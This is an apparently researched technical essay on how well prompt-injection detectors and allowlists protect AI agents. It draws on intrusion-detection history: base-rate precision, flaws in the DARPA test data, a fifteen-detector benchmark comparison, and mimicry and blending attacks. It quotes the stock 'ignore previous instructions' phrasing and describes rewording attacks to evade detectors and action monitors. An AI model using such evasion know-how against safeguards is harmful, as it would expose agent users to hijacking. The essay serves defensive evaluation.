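The result is similar for detectors that read incoming text, as a gate does. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. Its precision was 89.3% with nine harmless prompts for every injection, but 7.0% with 999. At the running example's ratio of 9,999 to one, the same formula gives about 0.7%.

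A more capable model can improve precision, but not reliably. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded AgentDojo runs, at an assumed attack rate of 2%, precision was 9.6% when the monitor used Llama 3.3 and 32.0% when it used Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a second benchmark made of synthetic sessions, precision was higher with Llama (7.3%) than with Claude (5.4%).

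All these figures depend on hostile items being rare among everything the gate checks and on the detector's error rates staying roughly constant. Low precision is a burden only if each alarm takes up someone's time. The calculation for the office agent also treats each item separately, without combining evidence from several.

### How common are planted instructions?

The best estimate for the web probably comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of a public web crawl from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, then used a partly manual review to separate real injections from text that discussed them. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 10,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injection about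 every twelve days. With the 82% detector, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

This is a lower bound. The search could miss instructions that are worded unusually, written in languages other than English, placed inside images, or shown only to AI agents. The crawl also contains little material from behind a login.

Other problems make the figure a poor guide to what an agent will read. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, and more than half of those were in HTTP headers, which are technical information sent with a page. Many agents may never see these headers. Many of the operators' injections were defensive, such as instructions telling AI systems not to reuse the site's content. When Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other sources, only 13 of 15,387 were attempts to extract secrets. The rate was also lower on the most popular sites, which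 agents presumably visit more often.

The phrase search matched 20,350 pages, of which just under half contained a real injection. That implies a false-positive rate of about 1 in 112,000 pages, close to what Axelsson required. So a filter can have a very low false-positive rate if it looks only for a narrow set of known phrases. But nobody knows what share of the injections the search caught, and an attacker could avoid it by rewording the instruction.

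Google also struggled with false positives in its 2026 scan. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the scan used an archive of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. The scan covered static sites, including blogs and forums, but not social media. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not estimate what share of pages contained one.

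None of these counts covers email, where an attacker can choose who receives the message. The running example assumes that one item in 10,000 is hostile, which is about twelve times the measured rate for web pages.

### Raising the base rate

An attacker can raise the base rate by sending more hostile content. If someone sends the office agent 1,000 extra hostile emails in one day, the detector flags about 820 of them along with the usual 100 harmless items, and precision rises to 89%. A sudden surge of alarms therefore deserves attention even when precision is usually low. But about 180 of the hostile emails still get through, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed will send just a single email.

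Half of this detector's alarms would be real if the base rate reached only about 1.2%, or 122 hostile items a day. Axelsson doubted that base rates would rise enough to help, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. The same may be true of agents as they read more pages, although attackers can also use AI to write more attacks.

An attacker can also make precision worse. Articles that quote prompt injections already cause false alarms, so an attacker could send the company a stream of similar but harmless text until the staff stopped checking alerts.

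A defender can raise the base rate by choosing which items to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. The suggested remedy is to check interactions only at high-value decisions, such as a large money transfer, where attacks are likely to be more concentrated and a false alarm is easier to justify.

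Suppose that 9,000 of the office agent's daily items come from internal systems that no outsider can write to. Checking only the other 1,000 raises the base rate to 0.1%, reduces false alarms to about 10 a day and increases precision to 7.6%. Cutting the detector's false-positive rate by a factor of ten would improve precision by the same amount. Skipping the internal items is safe only if outsiders' text can't reach those systems, and a customer's complaint copied into an internal database would break that assumption.

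### Error rates that change

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the content it screens. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. A gate that works well for the accounts department could therefore be unusable for the security team. When they added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data, the false-positive rate on similar prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but it hardly changed on the prompts from public collections.

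Abbasi and colleagues found the same dependence in records of agents' actions. Their simple statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a harder harmless group. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. The false-positive rate rose even more, from 19.2% to 65.7%, when the experimenters simulated a new set of tools by hiding the names of all the tools the model had learned about.

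In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), the best detector changed from one setting to another. A company therefore can't take the false-positive rate from a published test and put it into Bayes' theorem. It needs to measure the rate on its own harmless traffic, and again when the agent gets new tools or new tasks.

None of this contradicts the base-rate argument, but it makes any single precision figure less reliable. Error rates could also improve. Axelsson said that nobody had proved detectors unable to reach the required standard, and the phrase search shows that the required false-positive rate is achievable. It is difficult to keep the rate that low while still catching attacks that use new wording.

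### Alarms that nobody reads

Axelsson's calculation matters because a security officer has to investigate the alarms. An agent's gate can instead drop the flagged item automatically and let the agent continue. Nobody then has to investigate the 100 false alarms a day, and no analyst stops trusting the alarms because of them.

The false alarms still matter, because the agent loses 100 harmless items that day while avoiding 0.82 hostile ones. If these losses fall at random, they affect about 96 of the day's 1,000 tasks. The gate drops 1% of harmless items whether or not anyone is attacking, so the number lost barely depends on the base rate. The base rate determines how many attacks the gate stops relative to those losses, which here is one for every 122 harmless items lost. That may be acceptable if the attack would have emptied a bank account and the lost items were mostly newsletters.

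Automatic dropping also works less well if the agent has to tell users what it left out. In an office of 50 people, 100 false alarms a day amount to only two notices per person. But letting the item in is the right response to over 99% of notices, and users will soon learn to do so without reading them. OpenAI worried about the same habit when it designed warnings for unfamiliar links.

Another option is to send flagged items to a slower, more careful check. Akinrele and Gowda describe systems that pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a human reviewer. The detector then raises the base rate for the second check, from 0.01% of all items to 0.8% of flagged ones. If the second check recognises 90% of the hostile items and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 0.74 real alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 42%.

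That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the harmless items that reach the second check are those the first has already flagged as suspicious. If the second check wrongly confirms 10% of them, precision is only 7%. The second check also can't recover attacks the first one missed, so the overall detection rate falls from 82% to 74%.

### Combining evidence and waiting

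Precision stays at about 0.9% if the gate judges whole tasks instead of single items and flags any task that contains a flagged item. Attacks are more common per task, at one in 1,000 tasks compared with one in 10,000 items. But any item in a ten-item task can cause a false alarm, so the gate wrongly flags 9.6% of harmless tasks.

Repeated alarms about the same sender are stronger evidence than a single alarm. Suppose one sender in 10,000 is hostile, all of that sender's emails contain planted instructions, and the detector's errors are independent. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the sender is hostile by 82. The probability that the sender is hostile is 0.8% after one alarm, 40% after two in a row, and 98% after three.

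A detector's errors are rarely independent in practice. A weekly security newsletter that quotes prompt injections might trigger the detector every week, and the tenth alarm would add little information to the first. Evidence of a different kind is more useful. If a flagged email contains a request for the seating plan and the agent then tries to send that file to a stranger, the two events together are much more suspicious than another alarm about the same text, although the second event occurs only after the email has entered the agent's context.

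*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long a site should wait before acting on an alarm about a user. Acting on every alarm is costly because so few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper calculates the optimal waiting time using dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Because the optimal policy is hard to apply in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and outperformed common alternatives, including "m-strike" rules, under which a site acts after a set number of alarms.

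Waiting for more evidence works best when the suspected attacker can still be observed and early harm is limited. A hacker inside a network may keep producing evidence for hours, but a single hostile email can hijack an agent at its next step. A gate could hold a suspicious item while it gathers evidence, perhaps by checking whether other employees receive the same text. That delay is reasonable for a newsletter, but less so for an invitation to a meeting that starts in ten minutes.

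### Does an allowlist avoid the problem?

Suppose the office switches to an allowlist that covers 95% of the day's items and blocks the other 500. Even if the hostile item is always among those 500, only one blocked item in 500 is an attack, a precision of 0.2%. The allowlist is therefore a worse alarm than the detector, whose precision was 0.8%.

But the allowlist's low precision doesn't make its 500 refusals mistaken, because it refuses any item that nobody has approved, whether or not the item is hostile. No one has to investigate those refusals, whereas a detector flags items that look like attacks, and someone may have to find out whether they are.

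The allowlist blocks 499 harmless items a day, about five times as many as the detector would if it dropped everything it flagged. Some of these losses are easier to fix, because adding one regular client to the list admits all of that client's later emails. The rest come from people and pages the company has never dealt with, and losing them matters more when the agent's work often involves strangers.

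A company could also admit listed items without a check and run the detector only on the other 500. If the hostile item is still among them, the detector raises about five false alarms and 0.82 real ones a day, for a precision of 14%. The agent loses about five harmless items instead of the 499 it would lose with the allowlist alone, but it admits 18% of attacks from unlisted sources, all of which the allowlist would have refused. The false-alarm count and the precision assume that the detector's false-positive rate stays at 1% on unfamiliar material, where it is likely to be higher. An attack through a listed source, such as a hostile comment on an approved website, would not be checked.

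## How detectors have been tested, from 1998 to 2026

Precision calculations depend on error rates measured on test data, and intrusion detection researchers learned over several years how misleading those measurements can be. Their largest shared tests, in 1998 and 1999, used artificial network traffic, and researchers later found that oddities in that traffic explained some of the detectors' apparent successes. Tests of prompt-injection detectors have had related problems.

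### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared several intrusion detection systems on the same data, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues write in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the comparison was modeled on DARPA's annual speech recognition tests, in which every group worked on the same recordings.

The laboratory built a private network and generated its own traffic after considering two other ways to get the data. Recording a working network while attacking it would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. Removing private information from a recording would have required examining every email, file transfer and web session. On the private network, programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers at a small Air Force base sending mail, browsing the web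 and logging in to remote machines. Some of the emails were random text that matched the word patterns of about 10,000 real messages. The experimenters launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types amid this traffic.

Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, tuned their systems on it, and then ran them on two further weeks without labels. The test weeks included types of attack that the groups had not seen. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63–93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They caught fewer than 25% of the new attacks that disabled a service or let an outsider into a machine. Most systems also missed a variant of a known attack that differed only in that the intruder downloaded smaller files.

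One result favoured anomaly detection. A system that learned normal sequences of system calls, much as the 1996 monitor did, detected all 22 attempts by an ordinary user to take full control of a Solaris computer, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten rules detected 77% and 91% of these attempts, with fewer than one false alarm a day.

*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a second round with eight groups, 18 systems and 58 types of attack. This round added stealthier attacks and two weeks of attack-free traffic for anomaly detectors to learn from. At 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each category caught 72% of old attacks on average and 19% of new ones. Ten types of attack escaped every system. Some of the reasons were simple, such as rules that flagged a network scan only if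 it was fast and so missed slow ones.

Most systems raised well under 10 false alarms a day, but Lippmann and colleagues warned against misinterpreting this result. The artificial traffic was light, its mix hardly changed, and the groups had three weeks of it for tuning their systems.

### McHugh's objections

McHugh published the most detailed criticism in 2000, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He called the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation that he knew of, but questioned most of its design.

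McHugh's main concern was the background traffic. Every false alarm comes from harmless traffic, so a test can measure false alarms reliably only if its harmless traffic is realistic. The laboratory said that its traffic resembled that of real bases, but published no evidence that a detector would raise similar numbers of false alarms on both. Real internet traffic contains a lot that is strange but harmless, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and as far as McHugh could tell, nobody had considered including any.

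Traffic volume was also low. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits a second on four of the training days, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits a second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, which rise with traffic even if the detector doesn't change. McHugh pointed out that altering the timestamps could produce any daily figure.

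He preferred percentages, but false-positive percentages are comparable only when detectors judge the same unit, and some judge single packets while others judge whole sessions. The same problem arises with a gate that screens content for an agent. If the gate splits a web page into 20 passages and wrongly flags 1% of passages, it will flag about 18% of harmless pages, assuming its errors are independent. Its developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 1% per passage or about 18% per page.

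McHugh also thought the attacks were unrepresentative. Each of the four categories contained between 34 and 114 attacks, but in practice probes far outnumber the other kinds, so an overall detection rate meant little. In the test weeks, 45 attacks targeted a single computer. A group could have reduced its false alarms by watching only the few machines that were attacked, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of this.

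McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it didn't affect the outcome, and that the laboratory hadn't done so. None of this proved that the results were wrong.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found evidence that it had. They wrote an anomaly detector that they considered too crude to work. It examines one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection, records which of the 256 possible values occur in training, and later flags any value it has not seen. They used the first two weeks of data to choose promising bytes.

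When the detector looked only at the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. That would have put it among the leaders of the official evaluation, where the top four systems caught 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. Many of these attacks were on public web and mail servers, where unfamiliar addresses should not be unusual. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of traffic from a real university server, the same detector caught no attacks.

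A comparison of the two kinds of traffic explains why.

| Feature of incoming traffic | Artificial | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different sender addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different values of the "time to live" counter | 9 | 177 |
| Different browsers and other programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |

The real sample was four or five times larger, which explains little of the difference. With only 29 normal senders, almost any attacker's address looked new. The "time to live" counter, which each router reduces by one as a packet passes, also distinguished attacks from normal traffic. Several unrelated attacks had counter values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the attack-free training traffic. This is probably because the experimenters sent the attacks and the normal traffic from different physical machines, even when both used the same address.

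More serious detectors had benefited too. Mahoney and Chan tested five, four of which they had developed themselves, and checked whether the feature that triggered each detection had any plausible connection to the attack. All five detected fewer attacks when real traffic was added to the data. LERAD, one of their own, fell from 87 detections to 30, while the share with a plausible connection to the attack rose from 56% to 83%.

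Their real traffic came from one server and already contained some attacks, which may have hidden a few of the planted ones. They also acknowledged that judging plausibility was somewhat subjective. They examined only network traffic, so their findings don't undermine the good result for system calls, which came from records made inside a real computer.

Researchers kept using the data because they had nothing better. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described it in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* as widely used even though its artefacts were well known. Mell, Hu and colleagues, including Lippmann and Haines, who had run the evaluations, wrote in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the field had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems.

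### KDD Cup 99

KDD Cup 99, the table of network connections that Stibor used, is a processed version of the 1998 traffic. It was made for a data-mining contest in 1999 and stayed in use long afterward.

The table was made from the 1998 traffic and shares its faults. Mahoney and Chan did not test that traffic, but they expected it to have the same problems as the traffic they did test, because the laboratory had generated both in the same way. The table leaves out the sender's address, so detectors cannot use it to spot attacks, but the normal traffic is still more regular than real traffic.

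The table also has too many attacks. Stibor's samples contained about four attacks for every normal connection, so a program that labeled every connection an attack would have been right 80% of the time. Most of these attacks are floods, which repeat nearly the same event thousands of times. One day of the 1998 training traffic contained 4,341 web connections and about 528,000 packets of one type, most of them from a flood that lasted about 15 minutes. In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three quarters of the records in KDD Cup 99 were duplicates.

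A detector that recognises a few kinds of flood can therefore score very well on this data and still miss the rarer break-ins. The high detection rates Stibor reported for statistical methods are weak evidence of how well those methods would work on a real network.

### Fifteen detectors for prompt injection

Developers of prompt-injection defences often test them on data they made themselves. For example, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) wrote 847 test attacks for *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, then built a filter that scores each passage by its distance from harmless passages and from known attacks. In their test, the filter cut the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 41.0% and wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless passages. The test doesn't show how well the filter would work on attacks written by other people.

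In October 2026 Zhuowen Liu published *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a broader test of whether a detector's benchmark scores predict how it behaves inside an agent. Liu compared fifteen detectors, all models small enough to screen every tool result.

The test needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. Agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved what the tools returned. Nobody had to label the results because the runs included no attacks. AgentDojo produced 339 results, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, produced 1,533.

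Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and labelled any result that differed from its clean version as injected. Liu's first attempt had used a simpler search for the attack text, but it labelled every result carrying one common attack as harmless, because AgentDojo rearranges the line breaks in long text when it formats a result. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test was BIPIA, which inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

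The false-positive rates in the table below are for each detector's default setting. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted each detector's threshold until it flagged 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
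| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
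| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 (small) | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard shows the problem most clearly. It far outperforms every other detector on BIPIA, and a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. But on AgentDojo it catches one attack in fifty. It gives the highest possible score, 1.00, to the message "Password updated", which one AgentDojo tool returns after a password change. If harmless messages score that high, a threshold high enough to let them through will also let most attacks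 through. At its default setting, PIGuard would interrupt about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

Prismor falls from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rises from 20.1% to 95.2%. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks but catches just over a third of the attacks in BIPIA.

Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the models caught 54–78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. That is respectable for models with no special training, but they are much larger than the dedicated detectors, the best of which did better.

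Some kinds of attack got past nearly every detector and judge. For example, BIPIA includes instructions for the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector or judge that Liu examined on this point caught more than 20%.

### What the detectors had seen before

Liu searched PIGuard's public training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 complete BIPIA items, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA set aside for training. The 95.1% was measured only on attacks from the other half, none of which were in the training data, so PIGuard's developers had followed normal practice. But the attacks in the two halves are similar and appear in the same kinds of email and table, so the test resembled the training very closely.

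PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. This second overlap allows a nearly controlled comparison. In the τ-bench test, where the same attacks appear in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the items with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage once the surrounding text changed.

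By contrast, Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in five public data sets used to train Horizon-Labs. The data sets did contain documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which look much like what an agent reads. Liu concludes that a detector works on items whose form resembles its training data, whether or not that data included the particular attacks.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Only these two detectors have enough public information to check, the search finds only exact copies, and there are only nine unfamiliar InjecAgent attacks. Some results in the table also don't fit neatly. Sheltron was trained on agent-style inputs but caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half the attacks on each agent benchmark, although their documentation mentions no such training. Wolf Defender's developers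 report testing it on a benchmark derived from AgentDojo's attacks and keep its training data private, so outsiders can't rule out that its high score there reflects prior exposure.

### Why false alarms carry over better

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the ranking of detectors on one test predicts their ranking on another. The correlation is based on how many pairs of detectors are in the same order on both tests. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When detectors were ranked by attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, 0.28 is too low to be statistically significant. When detectors were ranked by false-positive rate, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which means that roughly five pairs in six kept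 the same order.

This makes sense because a false alarm depends only on the detector and the harmless text. Both agent benchmarks return records, lists and short confirmations, and a detector that mistakes these for attacks will do so in both. Detection also depends on the attack's wording and position. AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly, for example by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, and Prismor had trained on such prompts. InjecAgent's instructions inside product names are less blatant.

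False alarms do seem to come largely from format. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's records and kept only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default setting fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many attacks. Sheltron accepts a tag for a text's source, and changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they didn't make a poor detector good. At the 1% setting, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks without the labels.

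The order of the detectors carried over between benchmarks better than their rates did. Prismor's false-positive rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. A company could use published figures to rule out the worst detectors, but only if those figures came from tests on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool results in the two agent benchmarks.

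### Choosing a low false-positive rate

Liu credits the case for comparing detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate to PromptShield, a 2025 paper by Jacob and colleagues that also built a benchmark for the purpose. A score averaged over all possible thresholds, such as AUC, can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. On AgentDojo, PIGuard has an AUC of 0.83 but misses 98% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

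Akinrele and Gowda reached a similar view in May 2026 with a different kind of test, which classified prompts instead of tool results. They compared several families of detector, from word counts to transformer models, over repeated splits of the data. Transformers did best on familiar data and on the main unfamiliar set, but a simple word-based model stayed competitive on a benchmark of deliberately difficult cases. Liu's results provide a probable reason for such reversals, at least for PIGuard, because its training data is public and shows what it learned from.

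Akinrele and Gowda also point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a threshold that looks cautious in the laboratory may produce a different false-positive rate in use. Liu avoided this problem by setting each threshold on the same harmless items used for the test. This favours the detectors, because a company has to set its threshold before it knows what will arrive.

The thresholds for the 1% settings also depended on very few results. The main AgentDojo comparison had 585 harmless results, so each threshold depended on the six or so that scored highest. Those 585 appear to be 195 distinct results counted three times, once for each style of attack. If so, each threshold depended on about two distinct results. For one of the general-purpose models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 27% to 75% because of a few high-scoring harmless results.

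A 1% false-alarm rate is high by older standards. The 1998 evaluation had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so its benchmark of 10 false alarms a day was about 0.015% of sessions.

### How far the parallel with 1999 goes

In both periods, a detector could score well because of features of the test data that were missing elsewhere. The one-byte detector relied on the small number of normal senders, and PIGuard's lead on BIPIA probably comes largely from its training on BIPIA's own emails and tables. Testing the same detectors on other data revealed both errors.

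However, Liu's replay method avoids one of the worst faults of the 1999 data. The laboratory's attacks and normal traffic came from different machines, which left traces unrelated to the attacks. Liu's clean and injected results come from the same software and differ only because of the planted text.

A detector could still flag that text for its length rather than for the instructions in it. A product name with a sentence added is much longer than a normal one, so a program that flagged every long product name might do very well on the τ-bench test. Liu's study does not include a crude baseline like this, which would help show how much of Horizon-Labs's 100% comes from recognising instructions.

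In 1999 the best systems did far worse on attacks they had not trained on, but PIGuard did no worse on unfamiliar InjecAgent attacks than on familiar ones. A change in the surrounding text seems to matter more for detectors like PIGuard than a change in the attack, although the comparison covers only one detector and a handful of attacks.

Artificial traffic in 1999 made false alarms look rarer than they were. Testing on simulated agents might make them look either rarer or more common, because the simulated tool results are tidy records, while real agents also read long documents and untidy web pages. Liu expects the absolute numbers to change in practice. The detection rates are probably too high, because all the attacks were fixed in advance and an attacker who knew the detector could adapt to it. The study also leaves out commercial detectors available only as online services.

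### How to test an allowlist

All of these tests evaluate detectors. Detection and false-positive rates describe an allowlist poorly because it isn't designed to recognise attacks. Three other measurements would be more useful.

The first is the share of real tasks that the agent can complete using only permitted content. The share of items covered is easier to count but can be misleading. Suppose a list covers 95% of items and each task needs ten. If the missing items are spread at random, about 60% of tasks will have all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but if they all belong to the same few tasks, the figure could be as high as 95%.

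Liu's replay method could be adapted to test an allowlist. A company would take a sample of tasks its agent had completed without the list, check every source used in those tasks against the list, and count the tasks for which it would have allowed everything the agent needed. The tasks would have to be real, because AgentDojo's simulated world has so few sources that a tester could list them all.

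No one appears to have published the share of real tasks that an agent can complete when limited to a list of permitted senders or websites. In the closest measurement for agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues counted the harmless tasks completed with and without CaMeL, but the tasks came from benchmarks and CaMeL is not a list of sources.

The second measurement is how fast the list goes out of date. A tester can freeze the list, apply it to the tasks of each later week, and record how the share of workable tasks falls. This would show how often the list needs updating, and whether writing a new list for each task, as Chrome does, is worth the effort.

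Network data gives some idea of how bad this can be. Of the 24,924 addresses that contacted the university server in Mahoney and Chan's sample, 53% appeared only in the second half of the recording, and 45% made just one connection. An allowlist built from the first half would have refused more than half of the addresses that appeared in the second. A public web server is an extreme case because it is meant to serve strangers. An allowlist for an agent that reads mail from regular suppliers should refuse a much smaller share of senders, but there seem to be no published figures for any agent.

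The third is the amount of hostile text that arrives through permitted sources. The tester would sample items from those sources in proportion to how often the agent reads them, look for planted instructions, and report the number per million items. To show with 95% confidence that planted instructions are no more common in a list's sources than the one page in 124,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found across the web, a tester would have to examine about 372,000 items and find none. That is too many to read by hand, so the tester would have to use a detector and estimate how many instructions it misses.

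That web survey is the closest existing measurement, but it did not weight pages by how often any agent reads them. This share also appears to be unmeasured for allowlists that agents actually use.

A tester should take all three measurements on the same list. Adding a large public forum to that list would probably increase the share of tasks the agent can complete and slow the list's decline, but would also let in whatever strangers post there.

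## How attackers get past detectors

Most of the detector tests described so far used attacks written in advance. A real attacker can find out what a detector looks for and rewrite the attack to avoid it. Researchers showed how well this works against network and program monitors in the 2000s, and against prompt-injection detectors in 2025.

### Mimicry

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies pH, a descendant of the 1996 system-call monitor. pH slows a program down when its recent calls look unfamiliar, and the delay doubles with each mismatch. Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how pH works and roughly what it has stored as normal, since the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They also assume that the attacker can take over a program without making any system call, which is true of many common break-ins.

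Let A be the set of call sequences that the monitor accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's purpose. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M, the set of system call sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, is large because many sequences have the same effect. An attacker can pad an attack with calls that do nothing. Wagner and Soto found that almost any system call can serve as padding if the attacker makes it fail, because the detector pH doesn't check whether a call succeeded. A program can automatically search for sequences in M that pH accepts, and Wagner and Soto's program took less than a second per search.

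Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server, then took a published attack on that server, which pH detected. They searched for a version of the attack that pH would miss and found none, because the attack needed three calls that the stored patterns never allowed. They then gave up the attack's interactive session and aimed to add an administrator's account to the password file. The search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence produced no mismatches, so no threshold would have caught it. Finding it took a few hours once they had written the search program.

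The researchers checked the sequence against the stored patterns but didn't run it against a protected server, and they tried only one attack on one program. The experiment shows that mimicry is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

### Why judging form is not enough

pH judged the form of a program's behaviour, and the same form can have different effects. Like the 1996 monitor, it ignored which file a program opened, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended checking such details and keeping the stored patterns as few and precise as possible. Both measures shrink A, but an attack can still get through if any accepted sequence does harm.

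The same reasoning applies to a gate that reads text. A is then the set of texts that the gate admits, and M is the set of texts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. M is probably very large here too, because wording can vary so freely. The attacker's task is harder in one respect, because an attacker can look up what a system call does in a manual but has to try a sentence on a language model to learn whether it will sway the model.

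Rewording an attack doesn't get it past an allowlist of senders, because the list checks only who sent the text. The attacker has to place the text in a permitted source instead.

### Blending into normal traffic

Some network detectors use even simpler features than call sequences. PAYL learned how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length. Web requests consist mostly of printable characters, so an attack containing machine code stands out. Older tools for disguising attacks made each copy look different from the last, but did not make it look like normal traffic.

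*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how to disguise an attack as normal traffic. The attacker controls a computer that already communicates with the target, watches some normal traffic and builds a copy of the profile used by the detector PAYL. The attacker then re-encodes the attack using bytes that are common in normal traffic, and adds padding until the byte proportions match the profile.

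The researchers collected 15 days of web traffic from their university department, trained PAYL on the first 14 days (about 4.4 million packets) and let the attacker learn from the last day's traffic. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to learn the frequencies of single bytes, and 18 to 40 to learn the frequencies of byte pairs for a version of PAYL that counted those. Spreading the attack over more packets left more room for padding in each one. The table gives the smallest number of packets that got the attack past PAYL.

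| Normal packets flagged | Single bytes, 418-byte packets | Single bytes, 1,460-byte packets | Byte pairs, 418-byte packets | Byte pairs, 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
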